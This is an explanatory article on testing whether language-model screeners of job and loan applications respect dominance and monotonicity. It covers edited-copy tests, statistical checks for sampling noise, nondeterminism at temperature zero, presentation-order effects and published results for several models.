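"Annual income: $40,000. Monthly debt payments: $1,000. Debt-to-income ratio: 30%."

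The auditor changes it to:

"Annual income: $48,000. Monthly debt payments: $1,000. Debt-to-income ratio: 25%."

The verdict improves if the model now offers Leo more money or a lower interest rate, and stays the same if the model repeats its offer. A smaller loan or a rejection is a violation.

The auditor had to change the ratio because it depends on income. At $48,000 a year, a ratio of 30% would mean monthly payments of $1,200, which is $200 more than Leo stated and could reasonably be taken as a sign of undisclosed debt. Raising his stated payments to $1,200 would make the figures agree, but the copy would then show more debt than the original and no longer dominate it.

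*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, has one instruction for editing CVs that lists facts the editor must leave alone, and another that lets the editor adjust linked facts to keep the CV consistent. The second is safe for a monotonicity test only if no adjustment leaves the applicant worse off.

Leo's lower ratio favours him, so a rejection would still be a violation. But the auditor couldn't tell whether the model had misused the income or the ratio. Deleting the ratio from both versions would leave income as the only written difference, although the model could still work out the ratio.

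### Better, the same or worse

The rationale would lead us to expect a better verdict, but getting one doesn't prove that the rationale is faithful, because the model may also have used a factor it didn't mention.

An unchanged verdict is also often compatible with a faithful rationale. If Kim's score rises from 74 to 79, the model accepts her both times because both scores are above the pass mark. Even an unchanged score can be reasonable, such as when the employer wants at least three years of experience and gives no credit for a fourth. But if Kim's score is the same with no experience, three years and five years, the rationale probably cited a strength that had no effect.

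A cutoff can't explain a worse verdict. If experience never counts against Kim, the copy passes any cutoff that the original passes.

When the model answers only yes or no, the auditor should start with accepted applications, since the verdict on a rejected one can't get any worse. The auditor can still use a rejected application by weakening the strength instead of improving it. If the model rejects an applicant with three years' experience but accepts the same applicant with two, that is also a monotonicity violation.

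### Why scores reveal more than verdicts

Suppose the extra year lowers Kim's score from 74 to 71. That is a reversal, but the model still accepts her, so anyone who sees only the verdicts will miss it. A three-point drop changes the verdict only if the original score was less than three points above the pass mark. If accepted applicants' scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100, about one in ten are that close.

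Adding even one grade between yes and no can reveal more violations. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. They made ten altered versions of each case, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. The model could answer yes, no or undecided. Counting "undecided" as between yes and no, the verdict moved in the wrong direction in 78 cases. Only ten of these were switches between yes and no, and the other 68 were moves to or from "undecided".

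If the model gives no score, the auditor can estimate its probability of accepting each version by submitting both many times. With some models, the auditor can instead read the probability of each possible answer directly.

One weakness of scores is that models may round them. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for the probabilities of events, the models often gave multiples of 5%. Rounding can hide a small reversal but can't create one, because it never puts a higher number below a lower one.

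A probability can also disagree with the model's choice. In one of Rastogi's examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When he added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film and cited the new sentence. But when he forced the model to answer with a single letter, the film's probability rose only from 0.055 to 0.079, and an irrelevant sentence raised it more, to 0.089. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which output counts, preferably the one the employer or lender uses.

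Software that extracts the verdict from the model's reply needs checking as well. In 17.1% of the responses he could check, one of Rastogi's early extraction rules picked the option that the model had just rejected. With that error, he would have reported six statistically significant effects instead of four.

### When the edit changes something else

An edit can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the strength, such as making the text longer or clumsier. To check for this, the auditor can make another copy with a neutral edit of the same length in the same part of the file, such as changing "Bell's Hardware" to "Reed's Hardware". If Kim loses eight points with the extra year and seven with the new shop name, the test gives little evidence that the extra year itself lowered the score.

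Rastogi's experiment shows why this control matters. He added either a fact that the model had said was missing or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to the profile of either the candidate the model had criticised or one it hadn't mentioned. With three models and four options per question, adding the missing fact led the models to choose the criticised candidate more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original models had six options.

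His strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence rather than the missing fact. With six options, the model chose the profile containing that sentence more often when it was the criticised profile than when it was the unmentioned one. Editing text that the model has already singled out can therefore affect the choice, regardless of the edit's content.

The neutral edit must also make sense, because a model may react to nonsense. Rastogi took his irrelevant sentences from other profiles and changed their subjects, so one of them described a 1921 silent film as the 39th season of a Chilean football league. When he kept only the third of cases where the two added sentences were closest in fluency, the missing fact no longer had a significant advantage.

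Improving one strength can make it conflict with the rest of the file. If Kim graduated five years ago, giving her 12 years of payroll experience would make her file look false, and the model might be right to mark it down. Automatic editing makes such mistakes easily. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their software sometimes produced unlikely combinations, such as a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Such an applicant could exist, but a model might react to the unusual combination as well as to the religion.

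Small steps reduce this risk, and a program can catch impossible dates. Rastogi ran eight automatic checks on his edits before asking the models to choose again. One check rejected any edit that put a person's birth on or after their death. Only 32% of the four-option cases he attempted passed all eight. An auditor can tolerate this rejection rate because making another edit takes little work.

If the auditor asks a language model to "add a year of experience", the model may also rewrite other parts of the file. Castleman and colleagues told their models to add exactly the listed qualifications and keep the résumé within about 10% of its original length. In a sample pair from their paper, the stronger résumé has added experience with AI and automation, but it no longer has a line about managing suppliers' service agreements and budgets, and its degree is in computer science instead of business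 administration.

The first of these losses is unsurprising, because adding something to a text of fixed length usually means removing something else. A model that preferred the original might have valued the lost line. The auditor can avoid this problem by changing only numbers and dates by hand, as in Kim's file, and using a program to compare the two texts line by line and confirm that nothing else has changed. If an improvement needs a new sentence, the original should have a neutral sentence of the same length in its place.

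Castleman and colleagues also discarded pairs of résumés that differed by fewer than 120 characters, because they considered such edits trivial. That filter would be a mistake here, since changing "three years" to "four years" alters only a few characters.

An edit's position in the file can matter as much as its size. When the extra qualification appeared only in the résumé's summary, the models chose the stronger candidate in 67% of comparisons on average, versus 83% otherwise. Only 28 comparisons were of this kind, but the result is another reason to change a fact everywhere it appears.

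Some improvements, such as a better personal statement, are hard to make by changing a number, so a language model may have to rewrite the text. The auditor can then ask the same model for a reverse edit, which rewrites the improved version to remove the improvement. The auditor should compare the improved version with this restored one instead of the original, because the model has rewritten both.

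*RATE* (2024) proposes testing reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, by rewriting a reply to change one quality and then rewriting it again to reverse the change. If the first rewrite changed only that quality, the second should bring back the original scores. It didn't, which showed that the rewrites had also changed other things. Comparing the two rewrites with each other cancels out much of that unwanted change. Arcuschin and colleagues also compared two altered versions, one with more of the feature and one with less, and had another model screen out edits that changed anything else.

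An extra year of experience might make an applicant look overqualified, which an employer can sometimes properly count against them. This explanation is weak in Kim's case because her four years are within the advertised range. The auditor can test it by scoring copies of her application with three, four, five, six and eight years. Overqualification is a plausible explanation if the score rises up to five years and then falls, but not if it falls between three and four.

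Testing a series of increases can also reveal reversals that a single edit would miss. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant with $4,000 in her account whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough. But the paper also shows a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which increasing someone's working hours further turns an approval back into a rejection. An auditor who tested only the first increase would have concluded that more hours always helped.

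### Is the edited version really better?

Reviewers who know the job should read both versions and say which is stronger, without seeing any verdicts first or being told which version was edited. If they disagree, the auditor should drop the pair.

This review can show that an apparent improvement isn't real. In one of Castleman and colleagues' comparisons, the extra qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree and the other no education. Seven of the eight models declined to choose between them, which the researchers counted as an error. But an applicant with enough practical experience meets that criterion without a degree, so the models may have been right.

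The choice of question also matters. Earlier studies had asked people and models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues could not rule out that, beyond some number of crimes, one more might make reoffending less likely. They asked about bail instead, because they thought nobody could defend granting someone bail only after their record got worse. Similarly, an auditor of a lender's model should ask "Should we approve this loan?" if that is the decision the lender makes, rather than a related question whose answer might justifiably become less favorable when the strength improves.

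### Metamorphic testing

The edit test works even though nobody knows what score Kim deserves. Software testers often don't know the right answer either, so they can't check a program's output directly. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new tests from a program's earlier inputs and outputs, and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map of two-way roads. Suppose it gives 34 as the distance from c to a, by way of d and b. On a large map, it would be hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. If either check fails, at least one answer is wrong, though the tester may not know which, and all of them could be wrong even if both checks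 pass.

Until then, testers had usually discarded a test once the program passed it. Chen and colleagues built new tests from the passed ones. An auditor can do the same with any application that the model has already judged. Castleman and colleagues describe their comparisons of stronger and weaker résumés as a form of metamorphic testing.

### Monotonicity tests for trained classifiers

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) presents a method for finding monotonicity violations in classifiers, models trained to sort cases into categories, and distinguishes several versions of monotonicity. The edit test checks weak monotonicity, which requires that the result never get worse when one feature improves and all the others stay the same. Strong monotonicity lets the other features change in any way. Few lenders would accept this version, because they would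 have to offer the person with the higher income at least as large a loan, however bad the rest of the application.

A version between these two requires every feature in a group to stay the same or improve, and lets everything outside the group vary. If the group is the stated criteria, this is the stated-criteria test for dominance.

Their example is a small set of past loans in which a longer employment contract or a higher income never goes with a smaller loan. Yet a decision tree that fits every record offers a large loan to someone with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, but only a medium loan if the length is 10. A model can therefore violate monotonicity even when its training data do not.

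Finding the step from 9 to 10 with random edits might take a long time. Sharma and Wehrheim therefore train a decision tree to imitate the model they are testing. A logic solver then searches the tree for pairs of cases in which the better one gets the worse result, and the researchers try those pairs on the real model. If none is a real violation, they add the model's answers to the tree's training data and search again.

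The researchers trained nine kinds of classifier on ten data sets, and their imitation-tree method found violations in 68 of the 90 resulting models. Two methods based on random testing found violations in 58 and 42. Ten of the models were trained with LightGBM, which the researchers had set to produce monotone models, and the imitation tree found violations in two of these that the random methods missed. The random methods also caught nine models that the imitation tree missed, so finding no violation doesn't show that a model is monotone.

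The method needs numerical inputs, but an auditor could adapt it to a language model by generating applications from a template with blanks for numbers such as years of experience and income. The auditor could then use the imitation tree to choose which numbers to try.

### Edited copies or real pairs?

An auditor can get many more test pairs by editing copies than by looking for dominated pairs already in the pool. If each of 200 rationales cites three strengths, improving one strength at a time gives 600 pairs of an original and its edited copy. A pool of 200 items with ten independent, finely graded criteria contains only about 39 dominated pairs.

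The main drawback is that edited or invented applications may differ from those the model normally reads. Castleman and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, adding and removing qualifications as before. On average, the models chose the stronger candidate nine percentage points less often than with fully synthetic résumés and declined to choose ten points more often. Results from invented applications may therefore overstate how well a model performs. Editing one line of a real application is a good compromise.

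Pairs of real applicants have the advantage that the verdicts affected real people. But two applicants differ in many ways, so we can't tell from a violation which difference mattered.

An auditor with access to the model can combine the two methods to find which difference changed the verdict. Suppose Ben matches or beats Ana on every relevant fact, but the model accepts her and rejects him. The auditor can turn Ana's file into Ben's one fact at a time and submit each version. Since the model accepts the first version and rejects the last, the verdict must get worse at some step. If that step improved the degree, the model counted the better degree against the applicant. If it changed only the name, the name caused the change. One fact can alter the effect of another, so the result may depend on the order of the steps, and the auditor should try several orders before blaming any single fact.

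## Is it a real violation, or sampling noise or presentation order?

A language model may reject an application in one run and accept the same application in the next. So if it rejects Ben and accepts Ana, the employer can say that Ben was unlucky and that a second run would have corrected the result. When the model compares applicants side by side, the employer can also blame the order in which the model read them. Both explanations are sometimes true, and an auditor can test them by running the model again.

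### Verdicts as probabilities

Every application has a probability of acceptance, which is the share of runs in which the model would accept it if we kept submitting it under the same conditions. Suppose this is 70% for Ben and 60% for Ana. The model respects dominance, because the stronger applicant has the better chance. But if an auditor runs each file once, these are the chances of each result:

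| | Ana accepted | Ana rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ben accepted | 42% | 28% |
| Ben rejected | 18% | 12% |

The auditor will see an apparent violation in 18% of such comparisons (0.3 × 0.6). If all 39 dominated pairs in the pool with ten criteria were like this one, running each file once would produce about seven apparent violations, even though the model never favours a weaker applicant.

A violation is systematic if the model is less likely to accept the dominating applicant than the dominated one, or an improved copy of an application than the original.

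In the table, the apparent violation occurs 18% of the time, and the opposite result, with Ben accepted and Ana rejected, occurs 28% of the time. If p is Ben's probability of acceptance and q is Ana's, the difference between these two cells is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p), which simplifies to p − q. The apparent violation is therefore more likely than the opposite result only if q is higher than p, which would be a systematic violation. If p is at least as high as q, noise can produce an apparent violation at most 25% of the time, when both applicants have a 50% chance.

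If the model gives scores, the auditor can compare average scores or the share of runs that reach the pass mark. These measures can rank two files differently. With a pass mark of 70, a file that always scores 71 always passes, while one that scores 65 half the time and 80 the other half has a higher average but passes only half the time. As before, the auditor should use the result that the employer acts on.

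### Testing one pair

Suppose the auditor submits Kim's original application and the copy with an extra year of payroll experience 20 times each, using a fresh session for every run. The model accepts the original in 15 runs and the improved copy in six.

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives the probability of a gap this large if the extra year made no difference. There were 21 acceptances in 40 runs, and if the extra year had no effect, any 20 of those runs would be equally likely to be the copy's. Of the 137,846,528,820 ways to choose 20 runs out of 40, 715,885,422 include six acceptances or fewer. The probability is therefore 0.52%, or about one in 190. It would be even lower if the extra year helped Kim, so noise is a poor explanation.

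This calculation counts gaps in only one direction, which is valid because the auditor was already looking for a worse result from the copy before running the test. The auditor must also leave out the verdicts that first raised the suspicion, because they were the reason for choosing this pair and would bias the count.

Three runs of each file are too few. Even if the model accepted the original every time and the copy never, there would be a one in 20 probability of this happening by chance. Twenty runs of each are enough to detect a gap as wide as Kim's, but not a narrow one. If the model accepts the weaker application 70% of the time and the stronger one 60%, the auditor needs about 300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the violation at the usual 5% threshold. Eight acceptances against ten, in 20 runs each, could occur with or without a systematic violation.

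The auditor should also mix the original and copied runs together, because the supplier might change the model between one set and the next. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. They shuffled all their requests into one sequence, fixed the model's version, and repeated some requests at the end to check for drift.

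### Searching many pairs

An auditor who tests all 39 dominated pairs at the 5% threshold can expect up to two false alarms, even if the model treats the two members of every pair alike. The threshold therefore has to be stricter.

Holm's method, which Rajput and colleagues used, keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. It compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by 39, the next smallest with 5% divided by 38, and so on, and stops at the first probability that is above its threshold. For any result to pass, the smallest probability must therefore be at most 0.13%. A result like Kim's, at 0.52%, would be strong evidence if only one pair had been tested, but it would fail if it were the smallest of 39.

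The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs the auditor reports. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, used it to compare 22 models. With 39 pairs, results like Kim's would pass under this method if there were at least five of them. It suits an auditor who wants to estimate how widespread the problem is, but Holm's method is better for accusing an employer of a particular violation.

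The auditor can also use the search only to pick a suspicious pair, then run both files again and test only the new results. Only one test then counts, so the 5% threshold is adequate. Priest (2026) did something similar in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, a study of how AI systems resolve consumers' complaints about financial companies. He explored 2,000 complaints, then tested his main hypotheses once on 1,000 new ones.

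### Temperature zero

An employer may claim that its model has no noise because it runs at temperature zero. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and often draws the next token at random. The temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

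This ought to give the same reply every time, but commercial services still vary, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They vary because computers round the numbers they add up, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these tiny differences can change which token scores highest when two are nearly equal. Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation to changing server load, which changes the size of the batches (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). Ben's verdict could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service.

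A single different token can have large consequences if the model reasons before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Close decisions are the most exposed, because these differences barely moved token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly moved those between 0.2 and 0.8 when *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tested several models and processors.

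The variation may still be small in practice. Priest ran GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, at temperature zero and had it choose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one. When he later resubmitted the same texts, 97.2% of the decisions matched.

Temperature zero can also make a trivial difference look large. Suppose the model answers with a single word, and the probability of "accept" is 51% for Ana and 49% for Ben. At temperature zero, it will accept her and reject him almost every time, so the auditor might count 20 acceptances out of 20 for Ana and none for Ben. This is a systematic violation at the setting the employer uses, but it results from a two-point difference that a small change to the prompt, such as an extra comma, could reverse.

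### The same facts in different words

Rerunning the same two files won't show how fragile such a result is. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (since revised to cover newer models), points out that repeated runs of an unchanged prompt all draw from the same probabilities, which change only when the text does. He asked models to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Adding four invisible characters to the question raised Meta's Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. He picked this example to show that such a shift can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does.

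Another of his tests is closer to a monotonicity test. In the original question, adding the word "only" before the $200 price raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight. He then made the same edit in 1,024 versions of the question that differed only in wording and layout, and the probability rose in 347, fell in 429 and stayed the same in 248. If he had tried only one version, he might have reported an increase or a decrease, depending on which one he chose.

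Priest's measurements of Jev suggest that rewording a complaint affects the result more than rerunning it does. When he submitted the same complaint twice, an average of 2.1% of the probability moved from one remedy to another. Reversing the order of the options moved 5.8%, and having a different model paraphrase the complaint moved 9.1%. The paraphrases sometimes changed a fact, but when he kept only rewrites that passed a fact check, two versions of a complaint still led GPT-4o-mini to different decisions about money almost as often as before.

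An auditor should therefore spread the runs over several neutral rewordings and test both the stronger and the weaker application with each one. Ten rewordings with two runs each require no more runs than one wording used 20 times. If wording alone decided which application did better, the stronger one would do worse in at least nine of the ten rewordings only about 1% of the time.

### Twenty runs for every résumé

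Roy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but the answers could still vary, so they ran each model 20 times on every résumé. Their 14 job descriptions came from India and covered computing, legal services, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job, they had GPT-5.6 write a baseline résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones.

They then chose three required qualifications and removed every combination of one, two or all three, which gave seven weaker résumés. Adding three preferred qualifications in the same way gave seven stronger ones. With the baseline, that makes 15 résumés per job and 210 in total. Every stronger version dominates the baseline, which dominates every weaker version.

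Fifteen people who knew the fields compared some of the edited résumés with the baselines. About 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order, so a few of the edits may not have made a résumé clearly better or worse.

The four models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The researchers asked for judgments in six ways:

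- shortlist or reject
- a suitability grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés, with ties allowed
- a ranking of four résumés

For the first three, they checked whether a model's average judgment over the 20 runs moved in the expected direction. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which it did.

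| Model | Three required removed: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 | Three preferred added: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

Scores from 0 to 100 responded most reliably. Removing one required qualification lowered the score in 11 to 14 jobs, depending on the model, while the shortlisting rate fell in 0 to 10.

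The remaining jobs aren't necessarily violations. The average didn't change in some and may have moved the wrong way in others, and the published counts don't separate the two. When the researchers added preferred qualifications, many yes-or-no verdicts couldn't improve, because a model that always shortlists the baseline résumé can't shortlist a better one more often.

Some of the fitted effects of individual qualifications have the wrong sign. For a backend engineer, removing the evidence of automated testing, a required skill, raised the score DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave by an estimated 1.96 points and the score Nemotron-3-Ultra gave by 0.68. For a hospital operations manager, adding experience with a hospital information system lowered MiniMax-M3's score by 1.82 points and Nemotron-3-Ultra's by 0.56. Roy and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates, so an auditor should treat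 them as possible violations to check with fresh runs.

Some models also missed removed qualifications. With the rubric, all four reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a model treats a deleted skill as still present, an unchanged score reflects a reading error rather than a strange weighting of that skill.

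The researchers also varied the names on the résumés. On average, surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes made no significant difference to the scores. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although it had scored the baseline résumé at 85 under both names. Nemotron-3-Ultra produced a gap of the same size in the opposite direction for another pair of names. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so some of the gaps may be noise, but they are larger than many differences that an auditor might call a violation after a single run.

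### Which applicant came first?

When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés at once, all four chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the two models were more likely to choose the weaker one in that order, but this doesn't follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

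The same pattern appeared when the researchers put four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely choice overall, but its chance of being chosen was highest at the end of the list and fell as it moved towards the top.

Rozado found the opposite bias. He gave 22 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, a job description and two closely matched CVs, and collected 30,690 decisions across 70 occupations. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one significantly favoured the first position, and one favoured the second. An auditor therefore can't correct for order by assuming that all models favour the same position.

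Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 options, only one of which was correct, in tasks such as medical diagnosis. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly favoured early options. With 160 options, combining answers from several shuffled lists raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two of the tasks.

To check whether presentation order explains a violation, an auditor can run each pair in both orders equally often. Suppose Ben dominates Ana, and the model chooses him in 80% of runs when he is listed second but only 40% when he is listed first. If the auditor always lists Ben first, Ana will win 60% of runs, which will look like a systematic violation. Across both orders, Ben wins 60%, so the model favours him overall but is strongly affected by order. If Ana won most runs in both orders, order couldn't explain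 the violation.

The stronger applicant should win at least half the runs when the two orders count equally. If Ben, the stronger applicant, won only 12 of 40 decisive runs, with 20 runs in each order, the result would be unlikely to be noise. A model with no preference between the two applicants would give him 12 or fewer wins about 0.8% of the time.

The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 120 for five applicants to more than 3.6 million for ten. For a long list, the auditor can move the first applicant to the end after each run until everyone has occupied every position once. This balances the positions but leaves most applicants with the same neighbours, so a random sample of orders is better if the budget allows. Labels need balancing too. When Rozado replaced names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time.

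An auditor can avoid order effects between applicants by submitting one application at a time. But the instructions still have to list the possible verdicts in some order, and Priest's results for Jev suggest that "accept or reject" might give different answers from "reject or accept".

### Who else was on the list?

Other applicants can affect a choice between two candidates even when presentation order and sampling noise do not. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to hire a nurse. One candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. The instructions gave the two skills equal importance, so neither candidate was clearly better.

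The researchers then added a third candidate with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care. This candidate was better than the second on patient care but worse than the first on both skills, so there was no reason to hire them. Adding them still made the models more likely to choose the first candidate. The researchers averaged the results over all six orders of the three candidates. They found the same effect in six occupations, except for GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, and warning the models about it didn't remove it. They note that applicants could exploit the effect by submitting a second, inferior CV under another name.

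Rajput and colleagues found a similar dependence in Jev, using nearly 300,000 requests to sort short texts by topic or purpose. They measured the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival, then added another label to the list. Even an absurd addition, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the rival changed them by a factor of as much as 1.7. These shifts were 1.2 to 3 times as large as the variation between identical runs, and they grew as the list got longer. When they asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the dependence almost disappeared, but Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

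These studies show how a dominated candidate could beat the stronger one, though none of them includes such a case. Suppose Ana, the weaker candidate, won a place from a list that included an even weaker applicant much like her, while Ben lost on a list that included nobody like him. The difference between the lists might explain both verdicts. The auditor can check this by putting Ana and Ben on the same list in every order, or by having the model judge each alone. If the model then favours Ben, he was rejected because of who else was on his list, which no employer would want to give as the reason.

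### When noise is the explanation

Suppose the tests support the employer, and over many runs the model accepts Ben 70% of the time and Ana 60%. Ben's rejection was then due to chance, and the auditor can no longer claim that the model follows a rule that favours weaker applicants.

Ben's rejection letter gave his "merely adequate" references as the reason. But his references and the rest of his file were exactly the same in the 70% of runs in which the model accepted him. The stated reasons therefore didn't determine the decision, since a rerun would probably have reversed it. Attributing the rejection to noise answers the accusation that the employer used a wrong rule, but leaves it open to the accusation that it decided arbitrarily.

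Priest argues that getting a different remedy matters to the person who complained, whether the cause was bias against a group or "a wording lottery". He cites Creel and Hellman's view that arbitrary decisions matter morally in themselves when one system makes them at scale. In his study, rewriting a complaint in a different style, with instructions to keep every fact, changed GPT-5-mini's decision about money in 6.3% of comparisons. Across 36 styles, 22.9% of complaints received at least one decision about money that differed from the others.

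The employer's best answer is that a reason can affect a verdict without determining it. Ben's average references may have cut his chance of acceptance from 90% to 70%, and the employer would then be right to cite them in the letter as counting against him. This defense is stronger when the chance of acceptance is low. If the model accepted Ben in only 2% of runs, his file would account for nearly all of the rejection. At 70%, an honest employer would have to tell Ben that his application usually passes but failed this time.

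Human recruiters can be inconsistent too, but they can't forget Ben's file and read it afresh 20 times. An employer can run a language model on the file 20 separate times in minutes, so it has less excuse for sending a rejection that the next run would overturn. It also can't easily call the process a lottery, because it never announced one and the applicants didn't have equal chances.

Running the model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces sampling noise. With 21 runs, Ben's chance of acceptance rises from 70% to 97% and Ana's from 60% to 83%, so the chance of an apparent violation falls from 18% to about 2%. This deals only with variation between runs. To reduce the effect of wording, Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and took a majority vote, but this only reduced the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money differed between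 versions from 4.1% to 3.6%.

Majority voting also makes a systematic violation more frequent. If the model accepted Ben 40% of the time and Ana 60%, a majority vote over 21 runs would accept him 17% of the time and her 83%. The chance of rejecting him and accepting her would rise from 36% with single runs to 68% with voting.

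## How often do language models violate dominance and monotonicity?

Most language models that researchers have tested rarely pick the weaker of two applicants when one dominates the other. Results from Castleman and colleagues imply a rate of about 2% or less for eight models and about 18% for a ninth. The models fail to pick the stronger applicant far more often, but usually because they decline to choose, which is not a violation.

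### Résumés that differ by one to three qualifications

Castleman and colleagues began each test with a résumé that had exactly the qualifications a job required. They made it stronger by adding one to three preferred qualifications, or weaker by removing one to three required ones. Each model saw two versions in random order and could pick one or abstain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of résumés, in case models favoured their own writing.

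The middle columns give the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the stronger résumé, first for résumés Claude wrote and then for résumés Gemini wrote. The last column is an estimate from the other figures.

| Model | One difference | Two | Three | Errors that picked the weaker résumé | All pairs in which the model picked the weaker résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87, 93 | 97, 99 | 99, 99 | 7% | 0.3% |
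| GPT-5 | 83, 90 | 93, 98 | 98, 99 | 10% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82, 88 | 94, 96 | 98, 98 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74, 82 | 93, 97 | 96, 99 | 12% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73, 84 | 90, 96 | 95, 99 | 16% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66, 73 | 84, 93 | 91, 95 | 6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50, 59 | 74, 90 | 86, 97 | 7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64, 67 | 74, 77 | 73, 81 | 65% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44, 50 | 66, 77 | 76, 88 | 6% | 2.0% |

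When a pair of Claude's résumés differed in only one way, GPT-4o-mini picked the stronger one about half the time, no more often than chance. But most of its errors were abstentions, not choices of the weaker résumé. For the median model, 93% of errors were abstentions.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. When Roy and colleagues tested newer models, a few individual qualifications still seemed to move scores in the wrong direction, though some of those results may be noise.

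### Why an abstention isn't a violation

Castleman and colleagues count an abstention as an error because their axiom requires a valid screener to prefer the better-qualified candidate. Dominance, as used here, only forbids giving the stronger applicant a worse verdict, so a monotone rule can give both applicants the same one.

We can estimate how often a model picked the weaker résumé by multiplying its error rate by the share of errors in which it did so. GPT-5 was right in 93.5% of pairs, averaged over the six columns of results, so its error rate was 6.5%. It picked the weaker résumé in one in ten of those errors, or 0.65% of all pairs, which is about one in 150. The same calculation gives about one in 330 for Claude Sonnet 4 and more than one in six for Llama 3.1 8B.

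The estimates are rough, because they give all six columns equal weight and the published figures are rounded. For software engineering jobs alone, GPT-5's correct choices and abstentions add up to 98%, which leaves about 2% for the weaker résumé, three times the estimate. Claude Sonnet 4's add up to 100%. (This treats the abstention figures as shares of all pairs. If they were shares of errors, they would contradict the paper's own breakdown.)

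Some of these choices may also be due to noise or presentation order. Randomising the order prevents order effects from favouring the stronger résumés overall, but a model that tends to choose the second résumé will still sometimes pick a weaker one because of its position. The figures are therefore rates of apparent violations, and the rate of systematic violations may be lower.

An auditor can still use these rates to decide how many pairs to test. At GPT-5's estimated rate, the auditor would need about 460 independent dominated pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. At Llama 3.1 8B's rate, 16 would be enough.

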